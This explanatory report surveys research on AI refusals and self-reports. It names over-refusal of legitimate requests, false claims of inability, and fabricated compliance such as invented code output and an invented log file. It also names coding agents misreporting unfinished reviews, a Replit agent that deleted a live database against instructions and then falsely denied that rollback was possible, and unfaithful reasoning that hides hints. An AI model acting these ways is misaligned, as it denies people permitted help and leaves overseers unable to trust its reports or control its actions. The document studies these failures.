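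A model may also discuss considerations in its reply that have little effect on its decision. In *Blind Refusal*, Pattison, Manuali and Lazar (2026) wrote 1,290 cases in which a user wants help getting around a rule. In most of them there is a good argument against obeying the rule: it is unjust, the people imposing it have no authority, they are applying it unfairly, or the user has a compelling reason for an exception. One user, for example, is a journalist facing censorship by an authoritarian government. Across 18 model configurations, the models refused 75.4% of these requests, although in 57.5% of their replies they examined whether the rule deserved to be obeyed.

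Pattison and colleagues conclude that refusal is "decoupled" from the models' capacity for moral reasoning. They report that the models examined the rule in 56.5% of refusals. Their percentages imply that the models helped in about 26% of the cases where they examined the rule and about 23% of those where they did not. Examining the rule therefore made almost no difference to whether they helped, at least with all the models pooled.

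The word "decoupled" may overstate the finding, though. A reply counted as examining the rule even if it concluded that the rule was fair, and the AI judge that labelled the replies found such examinations more often than human reviewers did. The judge also found that about 70% of the replies that didn't help cited a separate harm, such as the user's legal exposure. Pattison and colleagues think that figure is too high, but where a reply did cite a separate harm, that harm may have been the real reason for refusing. The merits of the rule also had some effect, since the models helped with 24.6% of these requests but only 4.2% of requests to evade fair and legitimate rules.

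### When the restriction starts with a law

The causes described so far lie inside the model or in its training, but a developer may have trained the model to refuse because a government required it. China's 2023 rules on generative AI prohibit content that incites subversion, harms the nation's image or undermines national unity, among other things. Companies have to check that their training data is lawful, and prevent illegal content by screening it and retraining their models.

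Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, put 145 questions about Chinese politics to nine models, submitting each question up to 100 times or more. When they asked in Chinese, the four Chinese models refused far more often than the five others:

| Model | Refusal rate |
|---|---|
| BaiChuan | 60% |
| DeepSeek | 36% |
| Ernie Bot | 32% |
| ChatGLM | 10% |
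| Five GPT and Llama models | 0–2.8% |

The gap was much smaller on 30 less sensitive questions, which counts against the idea that the Chinese models are just weaker or more cautious in general. Asking in English lowered refusal rates, but by less than the difference between Chinese and other models, so training on Chinese-language text can't fully explain the gap. ChatGLM, which refused least of the four, came out before the rules took effect. That fits the theory that regulation increases refusals, though Pan and Xu note that ChatGLM's academic origins could also explain its low refusal rate. They say their study is observational and does not establish that regulation caused the refusals.

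The refusals Pan and Xu quote do not disclose any restriction. One from ChatGLM reads, "I'm very sorry, as an AI assistant I can only provide objective information". Ernie Bot sometimes suggested changing the topic and starting a new conversation, then erased the old one. The refusal rates don't show how common such wording is, because Pan and Xu identified refusals by searching short replies for phrases such as "sorry", "I cannot" and "I do not know". A reply that openly cited a regulation would count the same as one that claimed ignorance. They argue that an apology or a justification makes suppression "less obvious" than a blocked page does, which is reasonable, but they did not test it on users.

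How a company restricts its model affects whether the model could disclose the restriction. A model could report a rule in its system prompt, but if the company retrains the model instead, the model may learn to refuse without being told the rule. Censorship can also limit a model through its training data. Pan and Xu point out that decades of censorship have left some events, such as protests, largely absent from the Chinese text that models learn from. A model trained on that text might truthfully reply "I do not know" when asked about one of those protests. The user would still not learn that the information is missing because of censorship, or that a model trained on other text might have it.

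## When a system misstates what it can and cannot do

Whether an assistant can open a link, run a program or set a reminder depends mostly on the software around the model. In *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants*, O'Brien, Alves and colleagues (2025) call access to such tools "a property of the deployment, not the model". OpenAI gave GPT-4 a tool for running Python code in 2023, at first only for paying subscribers who switched it on and later by default. For a while, "I can't run code" was true for some users of GPT-4 and false for others.

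A model can draw on its input and its training when it describes its abilities. The input may include a system prompt and a list of tools. If the list is complete, the model can use it to answer correctly, but developers may leave out things like account permissions or whether the app stores past conversations. The training text describes older chatbots, rival products and human assistants who can phone a restaurant, and post-training adds stock phrases such as "As an AI language model, I cannot...". A model that finds nothing relevant in its input can rely only on what it learned in training.

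A system can wrongly claim that it can't do something (false inability), or that it can do or has done something it can't (false ability). A user who believes a false claim of inability stops trying, so she never sees the evidence that would correct her. A false claim of ability, such as "I have set a reminder" from an app with no calendar, leads her to overestimate the system, and how soon she finds out depends on how visible the failure is. She will notice a missing picture at once and a missing reminder two days later, but she may never notice that the system based its summary of a web page on the words in the page's URL.

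### What the assistant did when it lacked the ability

O'Brien and colleagues looked for false claims of ability in WildChat, a public collection of conversations between anonymous users and a free chatbot that ran on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The chatbot's public source code gave the model no tools, so the researchers knew it couldn't browse the web, run code, receive files, produce images or remember earlier conversations.

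The researchers used AI models to screen 11,429 English-language conversations containing Python code, then annotated 754 candidates by hand. In 450 of these, the user made at least one request that assumed the chatbot had an ability it lacked. Some of these users may have been testing the chatbot, as their beliefs can't be determined from the logs. The researchers then searched the chatbot's replies for explicit first-person corrections, such as "I cannot" or "I don't have access". They also checked whether the same kind of request came from the same internet address, a rough stand-in for a user, in another conversation.

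| Missing ability | Conversations | With an explicit correction | Addresses that asked again in another conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web access | 221 | 25.3% | 18% |
| Calculation | 85 | 25.9% | 9% |
| Running code | 84 | 35.7% | 10% |
| Images, audio and other non-text output | 62 | 62.9% | 0% |

Of all 450 conversations, 30.7% contained a correction. Corrections were most common for images, which a text-only system can hardly fake, and nobody in the sample asked for images again. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that users learn about a limit when they can see the system fail. They also note that people who got a refusal may have gone elsewhere and stopped appearing in the logs, while those who got a convincing fake had a reason to come back.

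The correction rates are rough estimates. The search missed indirect admissions, and the rates for every category except web access are probably too high because the researchers excluded users who seemed happy to receive a program instead of a result. A missing correction does little harm when the answer is right, as it often is for simple sums.

The replies fell into five types, and one conversation could contain several:

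- The assistant refused. When a user asked whether it had run a function, it replied, "I cannot run the code myself."
- It answered with a qualification, for example by writing a program to extract data from a web page it had never seen and warning that the details would depend on the page's structure.
- It substituted another task. A user who asked for 56^79 times 9206 got a Python script.
- It fabricated compliance. "Sure! Here's the result of running the above code," it told one user, and then made up the output.
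- It attempted the task without mentioning any limitation. It calculated the Earth's temperature as about 0.6 kelvin, or −272°C, and the user went on to the next problem.

Some exchanges combined true and false statements. One user wanted to compare two data files and shared Google Drive links. The assistant asked for the files "as attachments", but when the user asked how to attach them, it said it couldn't receive uploads. Another user asked for a reminder to call someone in two days. The assistant replied that it had set one for 2pm, a time the user hadn't mentioned.

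Pushing back did not reliably show whether a stated limit was real. One user asked for the contents of a log file. The assistant correctly replied that it had no access and that the file's address was only a placeholder from its own example, but after repeated requests it invented a log. In a different conversation, the assistant declined to work out a probability, then calculated an approximate one when the user asked for it. A user who has learned from exchanges like the second that the assistant can do what it says it can't if asked again will be badly misled by exchanges like the first.

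The assistant could also give the wrong kind of reason for refusing. It refused one request to extract data from a website, saying that doing so was "unethical and against the policies of OpenAI", although it had no web access. Someone who believed this explanation might look for a chatbot with looser rules instead of one with web access.

These logs cannot reveal how common false inability is. The chatbot had no tools, so whenever it denied having one, it was right.

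### Rates in newer systems

The WildChat conversations date from April 2023 to May 2024, and models have changed a lot since then. In *The Reasoning Trap*, Yin, Sha and colleagues (2025) ran a more controlled test on small open models. They gave each model requests it could answer correctly only with a particular tool, such as a question about the current time in a named town, and withheld the tool. An AI judge then decided whether the model had hallucinated, for instance by inventing a clock function and its output.

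| Model | Hallucinated with no tools | Hallucinated with one irrelevant tool |
|---|---|---|
| Llama3.1-8B | 62.5% | 99.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 34.8% | 54.7% |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning off / on | 4.1% / 5.4% | 36.2% / 56.8% |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning off / on | 5.1% / 8.8% | 46.6% / 50.7% |

The newer Qwen3 models did far better than the other two when they had no tools, but much of that advantage disappeared when the researchers gave them an irrelevant tool, such as a calculator for a question about the weather. The test with an irrelevant tool is probably closer to ordinary use, since most assistants now have some tools and lack others.

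When Yin and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B to reason before using tools, its hallucination rate when no tools were available rose from 34.8% to 90.2%. The same training without the reasoning step raised it only to 41.4%. The model also got better at using tools that did exist, so improvement at a task does not guarantee more accurate claims about what the model can do.

A false claim of ability can also take the form of an offer. *ToolHACE* (Ivanov, Pletenev and colleagues, 2026), a dataset of errors in replies that follow tool use, has a category called "Missing Tool" for replies that mention an action no available tool can perform. "Would you like me to book a table?" belongs there if the assistant has no way to book one. In this case the assistant introduces the false belief itself, without the user having asked for anything impossible. The dataset does not show how often this happens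 in practice, because the researchers deliberately inserted many of the errors.

The closest figures for frontier models concern claims about finished work. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) reports tests of eight proprietary and four open-weight models as coding agents, which carry out programming tasks with little supervision. The researchers asked the agents to review a set of files. In 67.9% of runs, the agent failed to read them all, and in 80.4% of those runs it either claimed a complete review or didn't disclose the gap. So about 55% of all runs ended in a misleading report. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had read everything.

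These agents could open files, so "I reviewed every file" misstates their actions rather than their abilities. But it affects the user in the same way as the reminder that nobody set, because she believes a job is done and has no reason to check it. False claims in such reports also tend to overstate how far the agent succeeded, as 69.3% of them did in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026).

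### Conversations that ended in delusion

Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, collected chat logs containing 391,562 messages from 19 people who reported psychological harm from using chatbots, mostly GPT-4o. An AI model labelled the messages and, on average across participants, marked 36.7% of the chatbot's messages as misrepresenting its own capabilities.

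That figure is probably much too high. When people checked a sample, they agreed with only 5 of the AI model's 14 flags in this category. If those 14 are typical, the rate would be about 13%, but the sample is too small for a firm estimate. Besides misstatements about tools and permissions, the category includes promises the chatbot can't keep, such as keeping information private, and claims to have a body, which are common in romantic role-play. The researchers also sought out people whose conversations had gone badly, so even an accurate rate would be weak evidence about ordinary use.

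The logs contain some evidence of how contradictory claims can affect what a user believes about a chatbot. One participant complained to a chatbot about its access to some material: "sometimes you tell me you do, sometimes you tell me you don't". The participant added, "I don't know what to believe with you anymore", but had already decided that the chatbot did have access.

### The Replit rollback

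The best-known case of an AI system falsely claiming that something could not be done dates from July 2025. Jason Lemkin, who runs a community for software entrepreneurs, was building an application with a coding agent from Replit. According to Fortune (2025), the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives, despite an instruction to change nothing. Lemkin wrote that the agent then told him it had destroyed every version of the database, so a rollback to an earlier state was impossible. "It turns out Replit was wrong, and the rollback did work," he posted, as quoted in The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database, faked data, told fibs* (2025).

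Replit's own documentation contradicted the agent. The Stack reported that it described rollback as reversing "any database changes". But the same passage referred to the development environment, where programmers try things out, and Lemkin had lost live data, so the right answer was less obvious than it looks in hindsight. After the incident, Replit began separating development and live databases automatically, and its *Data recovery* page now gives a different method for each. The history available for live databases depends on the customer's plan. A model that had learned the 2025 documentation perfectly could therefore give a customer the wrong instructions today.

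The tone of the conversation may have contributed too. The software engineer Sean Goedecke argues in *Do not yell at the language model* that a model's earlier messages strongly influence its next one, so pressing it to confess to mistakes makes further mistakes more likely. By the same reasoning, once a conversation is about a catastrophe, the model would be more likely to say "the data is gone for good" than "try the rollback button". Goedecke offers no experiment, and nobody has shown that this happened to Lemkin.

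Lemkin told Fortune that, in hindsight, he would have challenged the agent's claim. But a challenge may not be enough. In the WildChat log file, the assistant first gave a true answer, then a false one when the user persisted. In Lemkin's case, trying the rollback settled the question. Users can often test a claimed inability this way if the attempt is safe, but they have to know the feature exists, which is one argument for showing abilities in the interface instead of relying on the model to describe them.

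### Grok's suspension

Lemkin could at least test what he was told by trying the rollback. Users had no such test when they asked Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, why the social network X had briefly suspended its account on 11 August 2025. Grok told some of them it was suspended for accusing Israel and the United States of genocide in Gaza. It also blamed technical bugs, X's policy on hateful conduct, and wrong answers that users had reported, according to Dawn's *Chatbot Grok stirs confusion over suspension after Gaza claims*. It told a reporter that a July update had loosened its filters. Grok also called a screenshot of the suspension false, NDTV's *Elon Musk's Grok Account Briefly Suspended On X* reported.

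Musk called the suspension "just a dumb error" and said that Grok "doesn't actually know why it was suspended". He was probably right about Grok, although he had an interest in playing the matter down, and RTHK's *AI chatbot Grok left smarting by Gaza 'genocide' row* (2025) notes that there was no official explanation. The platform suspends accounts, and a model can't find the reason by examining itself. It could report the reason only if that reason was in the text it receives or can search.

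Some of Grok's stories are compatible, since X could have treated the posts about Gaza as hateful conduct, but the denial contradicts all the others. A user who asked once would have seen one confident answer and had little reason to doubt it. People noticed the conflict only because many of them asked and compared the replies. Asking again in a new conversation can expose an invented reason in the same way. Getting the same answer twice proves much less, because a model that has learned something false about itself may repeat it every time.

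## Whether a model's account of its own behaviour is confabulated

Grok had no access to information about why X suspended its account. Most of a chatbot's answers and refusals come from the model itself, but that helps it explain them only if the explanation draws on information about what caused them.

A confabulation is a sincere-sounding explanation of one's own behaviour, produced without access to what caused that behaviour. It is easy to confuse with lying, error and simplification. Suppose the farm supplier's system prompt limits the assistant to orders and deliveries, so it refuses the question about storing pesticides.

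- The assistant lies if it represents the rule as its reason and tells the manager something else.
- It makes an error if it draws on the rule but misreads it, for example as a ban on discussing chemicals.
- It simplifies if it replies "I only handle orders", which leaves out deliveries and the supplier's role but does name part of the cause.
- It confabulates if it says that storage advice could be dangerous simply because such reasons usually follow such refusals.

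The same sentence could be a lie or a confabulation. A confabulation can also happen to be true, so checking whether a stated reason is correct in one case doesn't show how the model arrived at that reason.

### Confabulation in people

Psychologists studied this in people long before chatbots existed. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes a study in which shoppers were asked to pick the best of several identical pairs of stockings. They chose the far-right pair about four times as often as the far-left pair, yet they explained their choices by the quality of the fabric, and nobody mentioned position. Nisbett and Wilson proposed that people may have little or no direct access to their higher mental processes, and that they instead infer a plausible cause for their behaviour. These inferences are often right, because the plausible cause is often the real one.

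*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that treating the stocking study as evidence against introspection misidentifies what introspection is supposed to reveal. A shopper might be right that she liked the feel of one pair best without knowing that its position helped cause that preference.

Patients whose surgeons cut the nerve fibres between the brain's two halves to treat severe epilepsy are a clearer case. In one experiment, researchers showed such a patient's right hemisphere a snowy field and the left hemisphere, which handles most speech, a chicken claw. The patient's left hand, which the right hemisphere controls, picked a picture of a shovel. The left hemisphere had not seen the snow, and when researchers asked about the choice, the patient said that you would use a shovel to clean out the chicken coop.

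Healthy people do something similar when an experimenter tricks them, an effect called choice blindness. In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues asked people which of two faces they found more attractive, handed them the photograph they had chosen, and asked them to explain the choice. In 3 of 15 trials, the experimenters used sleight of hand to give them the face they had rejected. According to *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children*, participants failed to notice 87% of the swaps at the time, and 70% were still undetected after the experiment. Some participants justified their choice by features that only the rejected face had, which cannot have been their reasons for choosing the other one.

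A listener would have had trouble telling these invented reasons from real ones. *Sad Facial Expressions Increase Choice Blindness* describes comparisons that found no significant difference between the two in certainty, specificity, emotionality or the other language features compared. But people may detect the swap without reporting it, since *Restoring sight in choice blindness* presents evidence of covert detection from people's pupils and behaviour. The experiments show that people can fluently explain a choice they never made, which leaves open whether they also invent their reasons for the choices they did make.

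### Sarkar's argument and the stored states

Sarkar's case that language models cannot explain themselves has three steps.

1. An explanation is a new stretch of predicted text, which the model produces in the same way as any other text.
2. That process has no record of why the model produced the earlier text.
3. So if the explanation matches the cause, it does so by accident.

The first step is true but proves little. A model also predicts tokens when it copies a sentence from its input, and the copy is usually accurate because the prediction draws on that sentence. The argument therefore depends on the second step. Sarkar states that step with an "if", but the paper's title omits the condition.

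There is a good reply to the second step. Most chatbots run on transformers, a type of network in which an operation called attention lets each new token draw on the hidden states of the tokens before it. Software normally stores what attention needs from those states to avoid recalculating it. Even if the software discards this data, the model can rebuild the same states from the same text, because a token's hidden states depend only on that token and the ones before it. So a model explaining an earlier answer can draw on some of the intermediate results that led to that answer, as long as the earlier text is still in its input.

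This shows that the model can draw on more than its own words, but not that it retains the reasons for what it wrote. A layer can read from earlier tokens only what the layers below it computed, so the final layer's results reach later tokens only through the word the model produced. The stored states also omit some causes, such as a filter that runs outside the model or the training examples that made it respond cautiously to a topic.

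A model also may not use the information available to it. Ordinary training can reward explanations that sound like good human ones without anyone checking them against the model's computation. An explanation may therefore match the computation only by accident, so researchers need to test it by changing the cause of the behaviour and seeing whether the explanation changes too.

### Hints that change the answer

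One way to test whether a model's account is confabulated is to give the model a hint and see whether the account mentions it. The researcher asks a multiple-choice question, asks it again with a hint that points to a wrong answer, and checks whether the model switches to that answer and whether its reasoning mentions the hint. In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues used an early form of this test on models that wrote out their reasoning before answering. For example, they attributed answers to authority figures or made the answers to the prompt's examples follow a positional pattern. Young (2026) recounts in *Lie to Me* that such features systematically influenced the models' answers, but the models' explanations never mentioned these features.

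Yanda Chen and colleagues applied the test to newer models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). Across six kinds of hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged 25% of the hints that had influenced it, and DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 39%. The unfaithful explanations were longer than the faithful ones, so brevity does not explain the omissions. A model that learned through reinforcement learning to exploit hints for reward disclosed this in its reasoning less than 2% of the time.

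Young then tested 12 open-weight models on 498 questions. In 10,276 cases the model switched to the hinted answer, and an AI judge found that its reasoning acknowledged relying on the hint in 69.7% of them. The rate depended heavily on the kind of hint:

| What the hint told the model | Reasoning acknowledged it |
|---|---|
| It had given this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believed this answer | 53.9% |
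| Tags attached to the question listed this as the answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expected this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone had taken this answer from the key without permission | 79.4% |

The models were most likely to fail to mention the influence of an expert or of an answer they had supposedly given before. A user would want to know about these influences, because a chatbot that agrees with her doctor may only be repeating the doctor's opinion.

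These percentages depend on the study's method as well as the model. DeepSeek-R1 scored 39% in the study by Chen and colleagues but 74.8% in Young's, probably in part because Young's hints were more explicit. A second method of classifying the same responses raised Young's overall figure from 69.7% to 82.6%. Young also counted a hint as influential whenever the model switched to the hinted answer, but a few of those switches may have had other causes.

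Users often read only the final answer, and a keyword search found mentions of the hints in only 28.6% of final answers, compared with about 87.5% of the reasoning texts. For one OpenAI model, GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 0% and 93%. The prompt asked for an answer, not for what had influenced it, so there was little reason for a short reply to mention the hint. Young's suggestion that models suppress the acknowledgement therefore goes further than the evidence. Asking "Why did you choose that?" afterwards would have been a better test of self-explanation.

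### Left out or made up?

An explanation that leaves out a hint might be simplified rather than confabulated. Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that no readable explanation could list everything that influenced an answer, so leaving out the hint may make an explanation incomplete without making it unfaithful. They tested three small models, whose explanations omitted the hint in at least 80% of the cases where it changed the answer. They then replaced the reasoning in these cases with three dots. This changed more than 20% of the answers in many settings, and 60% in one, so the written reasoning had often helped to produce the answer even though it didn't mention the hint.

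Zaman and Srivastava also sampled many explanations for each question to see whether any mentioned the hint. When the hint was a professor's opinion, one model had a roughly 90% chance of mentioning it at least once in 16 attempts. They take this as a sign that the explanations are incomplete. But a model that mentioned the professor in only 13% of its explanations would reach about the same figure, because 1 − 0.87¹⁶ ≈ 0.89, and a user normally reads only one explanation. When the hint was in metadata or a visual mark, extra attempts hardly raised the chance of a mention.

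Their objection shows that these tests can't establish that a model invented its reasoning. A student who has heard a professor's opinion may honestly find arguments for it and be persuaded by them, in which case the arguments are part of why she holds it. But if she doesn't mention the professor, her listeners will think her conclusion rests on the arguments alone.

Models can also give unfaithful reasoning without a planted hint. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looks for signs such as a model giving the same answer to two questions that logically require opposite answers, with different reasoning each time. For example, a model might answer "yes" when asked whether one river is longer than another, and "yes" again when the question is reversed, with a plausible argument for each. The paper reports that models trained to reason at length did better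 on these tests but were still not entirely faithful.

### How Claude adds 36 and 59

In the hint experiments, researchers infer the cause of an answer from the change in behaviour. For a few simple tasks, they can also trace the computation inside the model. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One pathway estimates the sum, while another works out the last digit using something like a memorised table in which 6 and 9 give a number ending in 5. The two results combine to give 95.

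When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the method children learn at school: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add the tens. This method shows that the answer is right, but it is a false account of what the model did, not just a simplified one. The model did use the fact that 6 and 9 give a last digit of 5, but the researchers found that it made a rough estimate of the total instead of carrying the 1.

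Anthropic suggests the model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating people's explanations but had to learn to do the arithmetic without such a guide. The same could be true of any skill a model learns in training, including deciding which requests to refuse.

The researchers also compared Claude's written reasoning with its internal computation. When Claude had to find the square root of 0.64, they found it computing the square root of 64 as an intermediate step, as its reasoning said. When it had to find the cosine of a large number, its reasoning described a calculation, but they found no evidence of one. Given a hint about the answer, it sometimes worked backwards to find steps that would lead there. So the same model's written reasoning can be faithful on an easy problem and made up on a hard one. These are only a handful of examples, though, and Anthropic says its method captures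 only a fraction of the total computation even on short prompts.

### Can a model notice a planted thought?

The best evidence that models have some access to their internal states comes from experiments that alter those states directly. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) identified the pattern of internal activity for a word such as "dust" and added it to the hidden states of Claude models during a conversation. Lindsey told the model in the prompt that a researcher might inject a "thought" and asked whether it detected one. At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and correctly named the injected word in about 20% of trials. In 100 trials without an injection, it never claimed to detect one.

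The model had to report the injection before it mentioned the word, so it couldn't have worked out the answer by reading its own reply. The injection didn't just make the model more likely to say "yes" either, since the same patterns didn't increase its "yes" answers to unrelated questions. But the ability almost disappeared when Lindsey left out the explanation about injected thoughts and asked only, "Are you experiencing anything unusual?" Only 2 of 50 replies then suggested that the model had noticed anything specific.

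Another of Lindsey's experiments is directly relevant to Sarkar's second step. Lindsey inserted an irrelevant word, such as "bread", into Claude's side of the conversation, then asked whether Claude had meant to say it. Claude usually replied that it was an accident. It was more likely to accept the word as its own if Lindsey had injected the pattern for "bread" into its hidden states before the word appeared. Injecting the pattern after the word had no such effect. Claude's answer therefore depended partly on its earlier internal states, not just on the text.

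The model then made up a reason for having thought of bread, much as participants in the face experiment explained a choice they had not made. A single reply can therefore contain both a claim of intent that draws on a real internal state and a confabulated reason for that intent. Lindsey cautions that even in successful trials, only the detection and the name of the word can be verified, and that remarks about how the thought "feels" may be embellishment.

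### Two challenges from 2026

In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated the injection experiment using 821 words on two large open models. Both models often detected that something had happened without identifying what.

| | Qwen3-235B | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|
| Highest detection rate at any layer | 53.9% | 31.7% |
| Highest rate of naming the right word | 13.9% | 12.9% |
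| False alarms without an injection | 0 of 30 | 0 of 50 |
| Wrong guesses that were "apple" | 74.8% | 21.3% |

The models' wrong guesses favoured common, concrete and pleasant words, whatever word the researchers had injected. If the models had partial access to the injected word, their wrong guesses should have been related to it. Lederman and Mahowald think the model does detect that something is odd but then guesses what it is, and they compare this to Nisbett and Wilson's account of people. Some of the detections may also be false, because at one setting that produced many of them, Qwen also said 29% of the time that it felt as if it had hands.

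Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, question whether models detect that their internal states have been altered. In the original design, "someone altered my internal state" and "something here is unusual" are true in exactly the same trials. The researchers therefore added trials that left the model's internal states alone but used a prompt telling it that it was obsessed with a certain word. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B often reported these as injected thoughts. Even when offered "the prompt was manipulated" as a third possible answer, the models couldn't separate the two kinds of interference. The researchers couldn't run the test on Claude, since only Anthropic can alter its internal states, and their result doesn't apply to the experiment with the planted word "bread".

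They also criticize a type of experiment that seems to require privileged access, which is knowledge of oneself that an outside observer with the same evidence would lack. In these experiments, a model learns to predict labels that researchers have calculated from its hidden states. Simple classifiers that saw only the input did as well as the models, so the tasks don't require privileged access.

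Singh and colleagues also argue that privileged access would not be enough for introspection in a strong sense, which requires a model to represent its states as its own. A rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever an internal number gets too high would be accurate without any self-monitoring. This distinction matters for theories of introspection, but much less for users. Drivers can rely on a fuel gauge because its reading depends on the fuel level. Similarly, a stated reason can be faithful if it reliably depends on the cause, however the model produces it.

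### Models that learn about themselves

Training can improve some self-reports. *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) asked models about their own behaviour in hypothetical cases, such as whether their answer to a given prompt would be an even number. Before any special training, the models did about as well as they would have by always giving the most common answer. After training on 30,000 examples, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 32.6% to 49.4% on kinds of task not included in the training.

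Binder and colleagues then tested whether a model can predict its own behaviour better than another model can. They trained Llama 3.1 70B to predict its own behaviour and trained GPT-4o, a generally stronger model, on the same facts about Llama. Llama's predictions were more accurate by 17 percentage points. They take this as evidence of privileged access, although the advantage could also come from differences between the two models. It did not extend to behaviour that involves long outputs, such as writing a story. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) reports that frontier models have privileged access to their own tendencies, but that this ability does not easily transfer between tasks.

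A model that can predict its own behaviour may still be unable to explain it. In a study that Lindsey summarises, Dillon Plunkett and colleagues came closer to testing whether models can report the reasons for their choices. They trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to make decisions using randomly chosen weights for the options' attributes. A model choosing between flats might, for example, learn to give size a large weight and price a small one. The models could then report these weights accurately without seeing their own choices, and further training improved the reports.

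This is the clearest exception to the claim that a model's stated reasons match the real causes only by accident, because nobody could have guessed random weights from common sense. Singh and colleagues point out that the models may be recalling stored facts about themselves instead of observing their own decision process. Even so, a model that told a user "I chose this flat mainly for its size" would have been giving a true account of the decision.

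### What this means for refusals

The self-reports that researchers have shown to be false or misleading are about how a model added two numbers, whether it ran a calculation, why it "said" a word that someone else had inserted, and what influenced its answer to a multiple-choice question. Most of these results come from models that have since been replaced, and almost none are about refusals.

Anthropic's tracing work includes a few refusals, and in one of them the stated reason was mostly right. When the researchers asked Claude which sport a made-up person called Michael Batkin plays, it replied that it could not find a definitive record of him. Claude declines to answer by default, and overrides that default when it recognises a name. When the researchers switched on the signal for a known name, Claude answered that Batkin played chess. Lack of knowledge was therefore a real cause of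 the refusal, as the reply implied, although Claude had not searched any records.

A refusal that comes from a rule in the system prompt is probably most like the cases in the hint experiments. Those experiments show that a model may follow text in its input without mentioning it in its reasoning, so an assistant won't necessarily name the rule. A refusal that comes from training is more like the addition of 36 and 59, because the model has learned what to do without necessarily learning to describe how it does it.

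A researcher could adapt the hint method to test this. They could ask the farm supplier's assistant about pesticide storage with and without the rule that limits it to orders, keep the cases where it refuses only with the rule, and ask it why it refused. If the assistant still cites toxic gas, it has misidentified the cause of its refusal.

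## Whether a model's self-description is about that model

To find out why an assistant refused one question, a researcher has to experiment on that question. Users often want to know something broader, such as whether a chatbot would stand by a correct answer if a user disputed it. The reply "Yes, I'd stick to the facts" is a forecast. Researchers can check it without knowing what causes the chatbot's behavior, by putting the chatbot in that situation many times and counting how often it gives in.

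A model can predict its own behaviour accurately without knowing anything specific to itself. "I sometimes get dates wrong" is true of practically every language model, and a model could have learned the sentence from articles about other chatbots. Someone who asks two assistants how well they handle dates may get the same true reply from both and still not know which is better. A fair test therefore includes a control question about AI assistants in general, such as "How often would a typical AI assistant do this?" If a model's answers to the control question predict its own behaviour just as well as its answers about itself do, the latter show only that it knows about AI assistants.

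Similar earlier comparisons gave mixed results. Binder and colleagues found that a trained Llama model predicted its own behaviour better than GPT-4o predicted it. But *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a study in which a model's judgements about grammar matched the probabilities it assigned to sentences no better than another model's judgements did. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) summarises a study that asked models to predict sampling temperature, a setting that controls how much randomness goes into choosing each token. Models predicted their own temperature no better than that of other models.

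### Asking twelve models what they would do

In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) applied the control question to nine evaluations of behaviour, including demographic bias, lying under pressure, cheating on a graded exam, and breaking an airline's rules for its customer service agent. They tested six small and mid-sized models, plus Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. They ran the last three with and without reasoning, for a total of twelve entries.

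Each evaluation measures how often each model shows the behaviour in each of several conditions, such as different academic subjects. The researchers asked the models to predict these rates with questions of the form "Out of 100 situations like this, in how many would you...?" They scored the predictions by their correlation with the measured rates. A model scores 1 if its predictions rise and fall exactly with its behaviour, and 0 if it gives the same number for every condition.

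| Source of the prediction | Average correlation with the model's behaviour |
|---|---|
| **Given a description of the situation** | |
| The model, asked about itself | 0.04 |
| The model, asked about AI agents in general | 0.16 |
| **Given the model's measured rates in other conditions** | |
| The model, asked about itself | 0.19 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, asked about the model | 0.28 |
| **Given the exact test questions** | |
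| The model, asked about itself | 0.24 |
| The model, asked about AI agents in general | 0.28 |
| Other models, asked about themselves (average answer) | 0.35 |
| **Without asking anyone** | |
| Other models' measured behaviour (average) | 0.53 |

Extra information improved the models' predictions, but asking about "you" did not. The 0.24 is modest, since a single correlation of that size would account for only about 6% of the variation in behaviour. The gap between 0.24 and 0.28 is within the margin of error, so the result shows only that asking about "you" was no better, not that it was worse.

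The figure of 0.35 makes the models' self-knowledge look worse than it is, because it comes from averaging many models' answers, which cancels out some of their individual errors. The researchers also compared the models one to one. The models' answers had a correlation of 0.27 with their own behaviour and 0.25 with other models' behaviour, so a model's description of itself fits another model almost as well.

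Larger models' self-reports were not clearly better. On the four evaluations that allowed a comparison, frontier models' self-reports scored 0.02 higher than smaller models', with a confidence interval from −0.12 to +0.17, which is too wide to rule out a real improvement.

### Would you give up a right answer?

One of the evaluations measures sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user even when the user is wrong. The model answers 20 multiple-choice questions in each of several academic subjects. Whenever it is right, the user insists that a different option is correct and asks it to reconsider. The sycophancy rate for a subject is the share of right answers that the model then abandons.

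Blandfort and Pawar asked Llama-3.3-70B how often it would change a right answer, and its estimate was 0% for every subject. Because the estimate never varied, it can't show in which subjects the model is more likely to give in. In the condition they use as an illustration, the model also estimated 0% for a capable AI assistant, so the first person was not the only problem.

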